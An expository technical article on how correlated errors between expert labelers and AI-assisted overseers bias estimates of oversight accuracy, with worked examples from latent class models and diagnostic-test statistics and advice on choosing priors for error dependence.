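# Priors on correlated errors between expert labelers and AI-assisted overseers

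## What is being estimated and why the data alone cannot supply it

AI developers rely on people to check what their systems produce. As the material gets harder, the checker often works with an AI assistant that looks up evidence or points out possible mistakes. Researchers measure the accuracy of these assisted checkers by comparing their judgements with an answer key. For difficult material, the key usually comes from domain experts, who also make mistakes. If experts and checkers tend to make mistakes on the same items, they will agree more often than the checkers' accuracy warrants. An analyst cannot tell from the two sets of judgements how often this happens, so the analysis needs a prior, which is a belief from outside the data about how often the errors coincide.

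*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind at Google DeepMind. Crowd workers judged whether each of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini model had written in reply to real users was accurate. Some workers saw output from an AI fact-checking assistant, which searched the web, quoted evidence and in some versions gave its own verdict. Three raters trained in fact-checking also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the "golden" label. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, workers who saw its search results and quoted evidence matched the golden label 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for workers without help.

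Both figures are rates of agreement with the trained raters. The quantity of interest is how often the workers were right, which differs from agreement when the raters' majority was wrong. The researchers reviewed some golden labels by hand and found them very accurate. But the gain from assistance was only four points, so errors in even a few percent of the labels could matter.

The general design is called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned it into an experiment. Researchers pick a task on which the model beats ordinary people but not experts, let non-experts work with the model without expert help, and bring in experts only at the end to grade the result. The 2022 trial used the existing answer keys of two question sets in place of experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable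 Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to users who lack the skill to verify software, with an expert evaluator who takes no part in producing the output.

Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision. That works if experts rarely err on the task, but oversight researchers care most about hard tasks. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects AI solutions with expert annotations of their errors, and notes that verifying such solutions is often difficult even for domain experts.

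### The quantities

Most of the vocabulary comes from medical testing, where doctors have long had to evaluate one fallible test against another. An *item* is one thing to be judged, such as an AI answer. Its *true label* is either flawed or sound, whatever anyone believes about it. The *expert labeler* and the *AI-assisted overseer* each either flag the item as flawed or pass it as sound.

*Prevalence* is the share of items that are truly flawed. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of flawed items that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of sound items that the judge passes. Both matter because an overseer who flags everything has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0. The expert's labels are an *imperfect reference standard*, meaning that they serve as the answer key even though some are wrong.

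The usual statistical tool for this situation is a *latent class model*, which treats the true label as unobserved and infers it, along with each judge's sensitivity and specificity, from the pattern of judgements. Early versions assumed *conditional independence*, which means that among items with the same true label, one judge's errors do not help predict the other's. The restriction to items with the same true label is essential, since two good judges often agree simply because both are right, and this does not violate the assumption. The assumption fails when, among the flawed items alone, the overseer tends to miss the same ones as the expert. Statisticians call this *conditional dependence*.

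The *error covariance* measures how far the expert's and the overseer's errors depart from conditional independence. Among items with the same true label, it is the probability that both err minus the product of their separate error rates. For example, if the expert errs on 10% of flawed items and the overseer on 20%, both would err on 2% under conditional independence. If both in fact err on 7%, the error covariance is 0.05. The *shared-error probability*, q, expresses the same dependence in a form that is easier to picture. It is the probability that the overseer is wrong on an item that the expert got wrong, which is 0.7 in this example.

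These quantities fix what an analyst should expect to see. In the notation of Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, adapted to the present case, let π be prevalence, S₁ and C₁ the expert's sensitivity and specificity, S₂ and C₂ the overseer's, and c_F and c_S the error covariances among flawed and sound items. The share of items that both judges flag is then

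π(S₁S₂ + c_F) + (1 − π)((1 − C₁)(1 − C₂) + c_S).

The first term covers flawed items that both catch, and the second covers sound items that both wrongly flag. A positive covariance adds to both terms and subtracts the same amount from the disagreements.

### Three numbers against seven

With one expert label and one overseer judgement per item, the data set reduces to four counts: items that both flag, items that only the expert flags, items that only the overseer flags, and items that both pass. The four counts must add up to the number of items, so only three are free to vary.

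Under conditional independence there are five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. Dependence adds the two covariances, which makes seven. Three equations cannot determine five unknowns, let alone seven. A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The overseer's accuracy is not identifiable here.

In an invented example, an expert and an overseer review the same 1,000 items. Both flag 420, both pass 420, and each alone flags 80, so they agree on 84% of items. Each row of the table below reproduces those four counts exactly, apart from rounding in the last row.

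| Account of the same counts | Prevalence | Expert sensitivity / specificity | Overseer sensitivity / specificity | Error covariance, flawed / sound | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect key | 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0 / 0 | no expert errors |
| Independent errors | 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.925 / 0.925 | 0 / 0 | 0.075 |
| Shared errors | 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.70 |
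| Shared misses only | 0.60 | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.03 / 0 | 0.40 |

The overseer is a better judge than the expert if their errors are independent, but clearly worse if the overseer repeats 70% of the expert's errors. Both cases produce the same counts, so the counts can't show which of the two to trust more. The numbers in the shared-errors line (0.9, 0.8 and 0.05) match a scenario that *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated for medical tests, where every standard correction for a faulty reference performed poorly once errors were dependent.

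The last line changes the prevalence as well. Suppose 600 items are flawed. Both judges catch 420 of them, the expert alone catches 80, the overseer alone catches 60, and 40 subtle flaws escape both. Of the 400 sound items, the overseer wrongly flags 20 and the expert none. These figures add up to the original counts. The 40 missed flaws are among the 420 items that both judges passed, and nobody could tell them from the sound ones by looking at the judgements.

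If the expert is right on 90% of items, 84% agreement limits the overseer's accuracy to between 74% (the overseer repeats every expert error) and 94% (the overseer repeats none). The counts alone cannot determine where in that range the accuracy falls.

### More items, more batches, more experts

Collecting more data makes the agreement rate more precise but does not settle whether the errors are independent or shared. With 1,000 items, the 84% agreement rate has a sampling margin of about 2.3 percentage points on either side. With 100,000 items, the margin falls to about 0.2 points, but the gap between the independent-errors and shared-errors accounts is still 12.5 points. Dendukuri and Joseph make the same point about Bayesian analysis, which combines a prior with the data. However large the sample, it can only narrow the result to the set of values consistent with the data, and the prior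 alone determines how plausible each value in that set is. In their application to two tests for a parasitic infection, accounts with prevalences as far apart as 25% and 100% fitted the same counts.

Splitting the items into batches looks more promising. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* restates Hui and Walter's counting rule that R tests require at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations. Two judges therefore need two batches with different prevalences, such as answers from a weak model and answers from a strong one. Two batches give six free numbers, which matches the six unknowns (two prevalences and four accuracies).

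The rule, however, assumes that the judges' errors are conditionally independent and that each judge is equally accurate in both batches. The second assumption is doubtful in the example, since a stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to spot. And if errors can be dependent, no number of batches is enough. Each batch combines one pattern of judgements for flawed items with another for sound items, in proportions set by the prevalence. When nothing restricts how errors go together within those two patterns, other pairs of patterns, combined in other proportions, give the same results in every batch. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) encounters this problem with language models as the raters. It argues that models share training text, benchmarks and alignment procedures, so their errors may be dependent in any way, which rules out the standard method of Dawid and Skene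 (1979) for estimating raters' error rates without an answer key.

Adding a second expert makes three judges, whose judgements can combine in eight ways and so provide seven free numbers. Under conditional independence, there are also seven unknowns, and the equations have a solution. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives it in closed form, showing how the associations between pairs of tests, and among all three, yield the prevalence and the error rates. The paper also warns that these estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails. Allowing a covariance for each pair of judges among flawed items and another among sound items raises the number of unknowns from seven to thirteen.

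Suppose the second expert trained in the same place as the first and gives the same label on every item, mistakes included. A latent class model that assumes independent errors can fit this perfect agreement only by treating both experts as always right. The result is the same as in the perfect-key line of the table, except that a second opinion now appears to support it. Majority voting has the same weakness. If three raters are each wrong on 10% of items, their majority is wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but on the full 10% when they are all wrong on the same items.

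A second expert is more useful under two stricter conditions. If that expert's errors are unrelated to those of the other two judges, and the expert's sensitivity and specificity are already known, the seven free numbers are enough to solve for the remaining seven unknowns, including the covariances. But someone must first establish the expert's accuracy by a more reliable method. Without such knowledge, analysts usually add assumptions to make the equations solvable. For example, in a worked case on bowel cancer screening, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* allows the errors of two rounds of the same test to depend on each other but assumes that the reference standard's errors are independent of both. That assumption may be sensible for cancer records, but in an oversight test it would rule out the correlation between expert and overseer errors that is being estimated.

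### Why errors might be shared, and what zero means

The expert and the overseer may make the same error for two main reasons. They may share a misconception, such as a claim that both learned from textbooks and that later research overturned. Or they may both trust the same AI output. The second is a real danger, since participants in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

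A *prior* is a probability distribution that represents what someone believes about a quantity before using the data. Assuming that errors are independent is itself an extreme prior on the error covariance, because it puts all the probability on exactly zero and none on 0.01. When Dendukuri and Joseph fixed both covariances at zero in their more general model, they reproduced, almost to the digit, the results of an earlier analysis that had assumed independence. Scoring overseers directly against the expert key requires an even stronger assumption, that the expert's sensitivity and specificity are both 1.

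Dendukuri and Joseph consider only positive covariances, because those arise most often in practice. That puts zero at the edge of the plausible range, whereas it would be a neutral default if positive and negative covariances were equally likely. A good fit can't justify assuming zero either, since the independent-errors and shared-errors accounts in the table fit equally well. With so few judges, the case for or against independence has to come from knowledge of how the judges work. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes such knowledge as the ideal basis for deciding which tests to treat as dependent.

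If the correlations between rater errors are not assumed to be zero, the model has seven unknowns, but the data supply only three free numbers. Dendukuri and Joseph therefore advise informative priors on at least four of the unknowns, and the resulting intervals are typically wider than those from an independence model. An analyst who does not want to use priors can report bounds instead, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* does, but those bounds also need an outside input, namely validated limits on how often the raters are wrong.

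## How assuming independent errors biases the overseer's estimated accuracy

When each judgement is simply "flawed" or "sound", one short equation links the overseer's accuracy to the agreement rate. Let g be the share of items on which the overseer agrees with the expert, e the expert's error rate, and q, as before, the probability that the overseer is wrong on an item that the expert got wrong. The two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because with only two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. To get from agreement to accuracy, the analyst subtracts the shared errors, which make up a share eq of all items, and adds the items that only the expert got wrong, which make up a share e(1 − q):

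overseer accuracy = g − eq + e(1 − q) = g + e(1 − 2q).

This holds for any prevalence and any dependence between the errors. The adjustment raises the estimate when q is below one half and lowers it when q is above one half.

From here on, the running example is the shared-errors account from the previous section's table. In it, 500 of 1,000 items are flawed. The expert is right on 90% of items in each class and the overseer on 80%, with an error covariance of 0.05. The expert therefore makes 100 errors. The overseer repeats 70 of them and makes another 130 that the expert does not.

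| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer right | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Overseer wrong | 130 | 70 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The judges agree on 770 + 70 = 840 items. Subtracting the 70 shared errors and adding the 30 items where only the expert erred gives the overseer's true score of 800.

When a task has more than two possible labels, such as "which step contains the error?", two wrong judges can also disagree. The adjustment then becomes e(1 − q − r), where r is the probability that the overseer gives the same wrong answer as the expert when the expert is wrong. With two labels, r equals q.

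### The independence correction

If errors are independent, the overseer is no more likely to be wrong on the expert's errors than on anything else, so q equals the overseer's own error rate, or 1 minus the overseer's accuracy. Putting that into the equation and solving gives

estimated accuracy = (g − e) / (1 − 2e).

In the running example, an analyst who knows that the expert errs on 10% of items and assumes independent errors estimates the overseer's accuracy as (0.84 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 92.5%. The true accuracy is 80%. An analyst who treats the expert as perfect reports 84%, which is much closer.

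The correction attributes too many of the 160 disagreements to expert error. An overseer with 92.5% accuracy and independent errors would be right, on average, on 92.5 of the expert's 100 mistakes, so the formula attributes 92.5 of the disagreements to the expert. The expert was wrong in only 30 of them. The formula also allows for only 7.5 shared errors among the agreements, when there are 70. As a result, the correction raised the 84% by 8.5 points when it should have lowered it by four.

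Assuming independent errors always raises the overseer's estimated accuracy above its rate of agreement with the expert, provided that agreement is better than chance. Such an overseer has an estimated error rate below one half. Independence sets q, the probability that the overseer is wrong when the expert is wrong, equal to that rate, and any q below one half produces an upward adjustment.

In the next table, only the error covariance changes from row to row. Both judges' accuracy is fixed, with the overseer right on 80% of items.

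| Error covariance | q | Agreement, which is also the estimate if the expert is treated as perfect | Estimate after the independence correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0 | 70% | 75% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 74% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 76% | 82.5% |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 84% | 92.5% |
| 0.08 | 1.0 | 90% | 100% |

At a covariance of 0.08, the largest these error rates allow, the overseer repeats every one of the expert's mistakes, and assuming independence puts its estimated accuracy at 100%. At 0.03, treating the expert as perfect gives exactly the right estimate, but only by coincidence, because the 50 errors they share raise the overseer's score as much as the 50 errors made by the expert alone lower it.

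When both classes have the same covariance c, the correction overshoots by 2c / (1 − 2e). The factor of 2 appears because, if the error rates stay fixed, each extra shared error also means an extra item on which both are right. Dividing by 1 − 2e magnifies the bias by a factor of 1.25 when the expert errs on 10% of items and 2.5 when the expert errs on 30%. The correction is therefore most sensitive to correlated errors on hard material, where an analyst would most want to correct for expert error.

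In the example, correcting the agreement rate improves the estimate only when q is below one third. (In general, the break-even point is (1 − 2e + 2d) / (4(1 − e)), where d is the overseer's error rate.) Independence puts q at 0.2, which is not far below that threshold. If the overseer repeats 34 of the expert's 100 errors instead of the 20 expected by chance, the uncorrected agreement rate is the more accurate estimate.

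A confidence interval would not reveal the bias. With 1,000 items and a known expert error rate, the 95% interval around the corrected estimate runs from about 89.7% to 95.3%, well above the true 80%. The one warning sign is agreement clearly above the expert's own accuracy. Under independence, agreement cannot exceed that accuracy, because even a perfect overseer would disagree with the expert on every expert error. If the expert is known to be right on 90% of items, agreement clearly above 90% would push the corrected estimate over 100% and rule out independence. Agreement in the running example is 84%, well below that limit.

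### Flawed and sound items separately

The simple correction has a second weakness, which appears even when errors are conditionally independent. Suppose half the items are flawed, and the expert misses 20% of the flawed ones but never flags a sound one. The overseer is wrong on 30% of flawed items and 10% of sound ones. All the expert's errors fall among flawed items, where the overseer is less accurate, so q is 0.3 although the overseer's overall error rate is 0.2. The correction therefore estimates the overseer's accuracy at 82.5%, when it is actually 80%. An analyst can avoid this error by estimating sensitivity and specificity separately.

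Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, derived what happens to each when an imperfect test serves as the answer key. In the notation of the previous section, where π is prevalence and the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the expert and the overseer, the error in the overseer's apparent sensitivity is

[πc_F + (1 − π)c_S − (1 − π)(1 − C₁)(S₂ + C₂ − 1)] / (share of items the expert flags).

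The last term in the brackets comes from the expert's false flags. The overseer correctly passes most of those items, but each pass counts as a miss against the answer key, which lowers the apparent sensitivity. Positive covariance terms raise it. In the running example, the covariance terms add 10 points and the false flags subtract 6, which gives the +4 seen earlier. The formula for specificity has the same covariance terms, with the expert's missed flaws replacing the false flags.

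The expert's false flags matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose 10% of items are flawed, the expert catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of sound items, and the overseer is again right on 80% of flawed items and 80% of sound ones. A third of the items the expert flags are then sound. If errors are independent, the overseer's sensitivity measured against the expert's labels is 60%, compared with a true value of 80%. If the overseer wrongly flags every sound item that the expert wrongly flagged, the measured sensitivity is 87%.

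*Bayesian Meta-Analysis of the Accuracy of a Test for Tuberculous Pleuritis* (Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues, 2012) reports a simulation that shows how large the downward effect can be on its own. In the simulated groups of studies, the new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the reference test caught only 60% of cases, and the two tests' errors were independent. When the reference was treated as perfect, the estimate of the new test's sensitivity was off by about 15 points and the estimate of its specificity by about 13. The 95% intervals contained the true values in 9% of runs with ten studies and in none of the runs with 35.

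The independence correction removes the penalty an overseer receives for being right when the expert is wrong, and if their errors are independent, it removes exactly the right amount. But positively correlated errors inflate the overseer's measured accuracy, and the correction magnifies that inflation.

### Measuring what assistance adds

Many oversight experiments care less about the overseer's accuracy than about how much the AI assistant improved it. It is tempting to think that errors in the key cancel when both groups face the same one. They cancel only if assistance leaves q unchanged. Subtracting the identity for unassisted overseers from the identity for assisted ones gives

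true gain = gain in agreement − 2e × (change in q).

In the test by Jain and colleagues, assistance raised agreement with the golden labels by four points. If 5% of the labels were wrong and assistance raised q by 0.4, the true gain would be zero. If 10% were wrong, a rise of 0.2 would be enough. There is no evidence that this happened, and the researchers' own review of the labels was reassuring. If assistance lowered q, the true gain would be larger than four points. The independence correction doesn't account for either change. It only scales the gain up, from 4 points to 4.4 if 5% of the labels are wrong.

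### Adding a third judge

With a third judge, a model that assumes conditional independence can also estimate the expert's error rate, which the two-judge correction needed as an outside input. *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005), an earlier version of *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derives the estimates algebraically, which makes the bias easy to trace.

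Let p₂ be the share of items that judge 2 flags. For each pair of judges i and j, let kᵢⱼ be the share of items both flag minus the product of their separate shares, so that kᵢⱼ measures how far they agree beyond chance. Judge 2's estimated sensitivity is then

p₂ + √(k₁₂k₂₃ / k₁₃) × √((1 − π) / π).

A judge who flagged items at random would have a sensitivity of p₂, so the formula starts with p₂ and adds a term for the judge's agreement with the other two, scaled by how well those two agree with each other. The estimated false-flag rate is p₂ minus the same first square root times √(π / (1 − π)). Prevalence is estimated by comparing how all three judges' flags vary together with how they vary in pairs. If V is the average product of the three judges' deviations from their own flagging rates, divided by √(k₁₂k₁₃k₂₃), the estimated prevalence is ½(1 − V / √(4 + V²)).

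This method assumes that judges agree beyond chance only because they are tracking the truth. If judges 1 and 2 also share errors, k₁₂ is too large. Since k₁₂ is in the numerator of the accuracy estimates for judges 1 and 2 and in the denominator for judge 3, the method overestimates the accuracy of judges 1 and 2 and underestimates that of judge 3.

We now add a second expert to the running example, who is right on 90% of items in each class and whose errors are independent of everyone else's. The formulas then give the following results.

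| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 90% | 97.6% |
| Overseer | 80% | 85.7% |
| Second expert | 90% | 83.6% |

Adding the second expert reduces the overestimate of the overseer's accuracy from 12.5 points to 5.7. But the model still overestimates the accuracy of the overseer and the first expert, because they share mistakes, and it underestimates the accuracy of the second expert. Anyone using these estimates to choose whose labels to trust would pick the wrong expert, and would also conclude that the overseer is more accurate than the second expert.

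Pepe and Janes had results from three hearing tests on 666 subjects, and a gold standard, a measure of true hearing status accurate enough to treat as correct. Among subjects with the same true status, the test results were strongly and positively dependent.

| | Sensitivity: estimated / true | Specificity: estimated / true |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 84% / 66% | 87% / 60% |
| Test 2 | 76% / 63% | 87% / 64% |
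| Test 3 | 90% / 75% | 69% / 46% |

Every estimate is too high, several by more than 20 points. The model estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, but it was 42%. Its probabilities for individual subjects were even less accurate. The 207 subjects who tested positive on all three tests each had an estimated 99% chance of being impaired, but only 63% were. The 162 who tested negative on all three, like answers that every reviewer passed in an oversight setting, each had an estimated chance below 1%, but 23% were impaired.

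Overestimates of this kind are common, and *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) builds on a 1988 result by Uebersax to explain when they occur. A latent class model sorts items into the two groups that best explain the judges' own pattern of judgements, then measures the judges' errors against those groups. If, once the group is known, the true label doesn't help predict the judgements, and the judges track the groups at least as well as chance, then the measured error rates cannot exceed the real ones.

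One of Spencer's cases is closer to an oversight problem than to a medical one. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates, in three differently worded questions, whether they had ever received a poor or failing grade, and compared the answers with the registrar's records. A latent class model with independent errors estimated that 2% of those who had such a grade failed to report it on the first question. The actual figure was 26%. For the third question, the estimate was 1% and the actual figure was 25%. The model's estimates for false admissions were accurate to within a percentage point. A likely explanation is that graduates who had forgotten the grade, or preferred not to mention it, gave the same wrong answer to all three questions, so their errors were not independent.

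### How large the bias is, and when it stays small

The hearing and survey data come from settings where dependence was strong. Simulations can vary its strength, and their results are less uniform.

*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* covers the widest range of conditions. It simulates four tests, two of which have errors that correlate at 0.5 or 0.9 among diseased people. Across 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence and accuracy, with 1,000 data sets for each, a model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9.4 points. In the middle 95% of results, the error ranged from almost zero to 40 points. The 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time, and only 5% of the time in samples of 5,000. As in the three-judge example,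 the estimates for the independent tests were also biased, with specificities that were too low.

Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) studied a milder case in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*. They simulated 500 people, each taking four similar blood tests and one culture test, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a sample. All five tests had a median sensitivity of 65%. Specificity was 90% for the blood tests and 99% for the culture test. Half the people were infected. In some scenarios, the blood tests shared a person-level factor that made some infections harder for all four to detect. They generated 1,000 data sets per scenario and analysed each data set with five models.

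When the dependence was among infected people, assuming independence caused little bias in the sensitivity estimates on average, although the intervals for the blood tests contained the true value about 80% of the time instead of 95%. But the model underestimated the specificity of the culture test, the one test whose errors were independent, and fewer than 15% of those intervals contained the true value. This bias grew with the strength of the shared factor.

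They also found that treating the culture test as perfect put the blood tests' specificity 10 to 20 points too low, and none of the intervals for it contained the true value. They conclude that assuming independence is much better than treating an imperfect reference as perfect, even when the independence assumption fails. This seems to contradict the running example, where the uncorrected figure was the better one. But in the simulation, the culture test was independent of the blood tests and missed about a third of infections. Treating it as perfect therefore penalized the blood tests heavily for being right when it was wrong, and they shared no errors with it that would have offset the penalty. In the oversight problem, the reference is the expert, whose errors may coincide with the overseer's. Their advice carries over if the analyst has good reason to think that the expert's errors are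 independent of the overseer's. Otherwise, following it could make the estimate worse.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) reports a more reassuring result about how much dependence a hidden factor can create.

Its simulations give two tests a common covariate, an unrecorded property of the patient that changes the sensitivity of both. Ignoring the resulting dependence generally caused little bias, even when the covariate had a moderate effect. When bias did appear, a model with a covariance term dealt with it well.

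Differences in item difficulty can make the expert's and overseer's errors correlated. If a share w of items is hard, and the two judges' errors are otherwise independent, the covariance of their errors is w(1 − w) times the product of their increases in error rate on hard items. Suppose half the items are hard, and that on them the expert's error rate rises from 5% to 15% and the overseer's from 10% to 30%. Although both judges are three times as likely to err on hard items, the covariance is only 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.005, and assuming independence makes the overseer's estimated accuracy 1.25 percentage points too high.

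Even in the extreme case, where neither judge ever errs on the easy half, the covariance reaches only 0.02 and q only 0.4. Reaching the running example's 0.05 requires much more concentrated errors. For example, the expert could be wrong on every item in one 10% group and right on all others, while the overseer is wrong on 70% of that group and about 14% of the other items. This fits the abstract of *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies*, which reports that the maximum covariance arises from a two-valued covariate with a very strong effect on both tests.

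The studies disagree mostly because they assume different correlations between the judges' errors. The correlation is about 0.04 in the moderate difficulty example, about 0.16 among infected people in the simulation by Keddie and colleagues, 0.42 in the running example, and at least 0.5 in the four-test simulations. Gradual differences in difficulty produce correlations near the bottom of that range, where independence is a tolerable approximation. Items that mislead nearly everyone, such as those involving a shared misconception, produce correlations near the top. An analyst who expects only gradual differences in difficulty can reasonably accept a small bias, but misleading items matter even if they make up only a few percent of the total.

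### Why a good fit gives little warning

Analysts often check a model by comparing its predicted pattern of results with the observed one. With two or three judges, this check is uninformative because the independence model can normally reproduce the data exactly. In the three-judge example above, the model fits perfectly even though all three estimated accuracies are wrong. Pepe and Janes conclude that data from three tests provide no evidence about whether the independence assumption holds, and they strongly advise against using latent class analysis in that setting.

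Four judges give fifteen free numbers against nine unknowns, which leaves some room to detect a mismatch between the model and the data, but tests often miss it. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, 2016) used simulations based on three real data sets to show that goodness-of-fit tests lacked the power to detect relevant violations at the sample sizes typical of diagnostic studies. In the 504-scenario study, the standard overall tests detected a problem in about two thirds of data sets, and in roughly half or fewer when there were 500 subjects. In an oversight experiment with a few hundred expert-labelled items, the detection rate would be at the low end of that range.

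Detecting a problem is also easier than locating it. In the same study, three common tools for finding the dependent pair of tests flagged the right pair in 10% to 12% of data sets and wrongly flagged the two independent tests in 50% to 65%. In one case, all four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the dependence raises the first pair's agreement from 82% to 87%. The independence model attributes the extra agreement to higher accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of the first two tests and fits their agreement almost exactly, at 86%. As a result, it underestimates the accuracy of the other two and predicts that they will agree 79% of the time when they actually agree 82% of the time, so the mismatch appears between the independent tests.

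The tools worked as intended mainly when the independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones. The independent pair then had the highest agreement, so the model's estimates were anchored to that pair and were close to unbiased. This suggests that two excellent experts with unrelated errors could protect an oversight analysis from the bias caused by dependence between two weaker overseers. The protection would be weaker if an expert shared errors with an overseer.

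More judges help to some extent. When Keddie and colleagues reanalysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand, the independence model fitted worst because models with too little dependence predicted too few patients with all-positive or all-negative results. But knowing that independence is wrong is not enough to choose a replacement. According to Subtil and colleagues, Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on Robustness of Latent Class Models* that models with different dependence structures can fit the same data equally well and still give different accuracy estimates.

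Allowing for dependence that doesn't exist does less harm by comparison, at least with five tests. In simulations by Keddie and colleagues, modelling dependence between tests in infected people when there was none reduced precision by at most 2%. Their most general model, which allowed dependence in both infected and uninfected people, was harder to fit, and they had to discard between 3% and 13% of its runs. The harm is greater with only one expert and one overseer.

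### The same assumption in audits of AI judges

New work on AI evaluation still uses the independence correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) studies when it is useful to have one language model judge another's answers, with human labels used only to measure the judge's error rates. The main experiments use multiple-choice benchmarks and treat the answer keys as exact. An appendix extends the method to fallible human labels. Without a correction, the judge's measured error rates describe agreement with the human annotator. The appendix recovers the true rates by solving a pair of linear equations, which requires the human's error rates and the assumption that human and judge err independently given the true label.

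In the running example, with the AI judge as the overseer and the human's error rates known exactly, those equations give estimates of 92.5% for both the judge's sensitivity and its specificity. Knowing the human's error rates does not remove the bias, because that also requires knowing how often the judge errs on the same answers as the human.

Assuming independent errors can reverse the decision about whether to use a judge. Choi and colleagues define an efficiency ratio as the number of human labels needed to audit answers directly, divided by the number needed to calibrate the judge for the same precision. The judge saves human labels when the ratio is above 1. With the corrected rates of 92.5%, their formula gives a ratio of about 2.6, so the judge appears to cut labelling by more than half. With the uncorrected rates of 84%, the ratio is about 0.86. With the true rates of 80%, it is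 about 0.56, so the judge would require nearly twice as many human labels as checking the answers directly. Of the two estimates available to the analyst, only the uncorrected one, which ignores human error, supports the right choice of checking the answers directly.

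## Choosing how to express the dependence as a prior

An analyst who drops the independence assumption needs a prior on how much the errors coincide. The prior can be placed on the covariance, the correlation or q, and once the two error rates are fixed, any one of these determines the other two. The choice still matters because a prior that looks vague on one quantity can be informative on another, and some choices allow the prior to put probability on combinations of errors that cannot occur.

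### Converting between the forms

Within one class of items, let e be the expert's error rate, d the overseer's and c the error covariance. For flawed items, e = 1 − S₁ and d = 1 − S₂. For sound items, the specificities take the place of the sensitivities. Both judges err on a share ed + c of the class, and dividing by e gives the shared-error probability:

q = d + c/e, or equivalently c = e(q − d).

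The error correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of the two judges' errors:

ρ = c / √(e(1 − e)d(1 − d)).

In the running example, e is 0.1, d is 0.2 and c is 0.05 in both classes, so q = 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and ρ = 0.05 / 0.12 ≈ 0.42.

| Form | Running example | Possible values at these error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Correlation | 0.42 | −0.17 to 0.67 |
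| Shared-error probability q | 0.70 | 0 to 1 |
| Covariance as a share of its maximum | 0.625 | up to 1 |
| Odds ratio | 13.8 | any positive number |

The odds ratio is the share where both err times the share where both are right, divided by the product of the two shares where only one errs: (0.07 × 0.77) / (0.03 × 0.13).

Unlike the other forms, q depends on whose errors are taken as given. The overseer repeats 70% of the expert's errors, but the expert repeats only 35% of the overseer's, because the overseer makes twice as many. A value for q is therefore ambiguous unless its direction is stated.

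### The limits on covariance and correlation

The judges cannot both catch more flawed items than either catches alone. Since they both catch a share S₁S₂ + c_F, that share can be at most the smaller of S₁ and S₂. Rearranging gives the upper limit on the covariance, and the same argument applies to sound items:

c_F ≤ min(S₁, S₂) − S₁S₂ and c_S ≤ min(C₁, C₂) − C₁C₂.

With sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.8, the upper limit on the covariance is 0.8 − 0.72 = 0.08. *Modeling conditional dependence among multiple diagnostic tests* (Wang, Dendukuri and colleagues, 2017) gives the lower limit as max(0, S₁ + S₂ − 1) − S₁S₂. Judges who catch 90% and 80% of flaws must have caught at least 70% of the flaws in common, so the covariance cannot fall below 0.70 − 0.72 = −0.02.

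These limits make correlation an awkward scale for a prior. In the running example, a uniform prior on ρ from −1 to 1 puts 58% of its weight on impossible values, and one from 0 to 1 still puts a third there. A correlation of 1 requires equal error rates. If the expert errs on 2% of items and the overseer on 20%, the highest possible correlation is 0.29. Someone could choose 0.29 as a mild correlation without realizing that it assumes the overseer repeats every one of the expert's errors.

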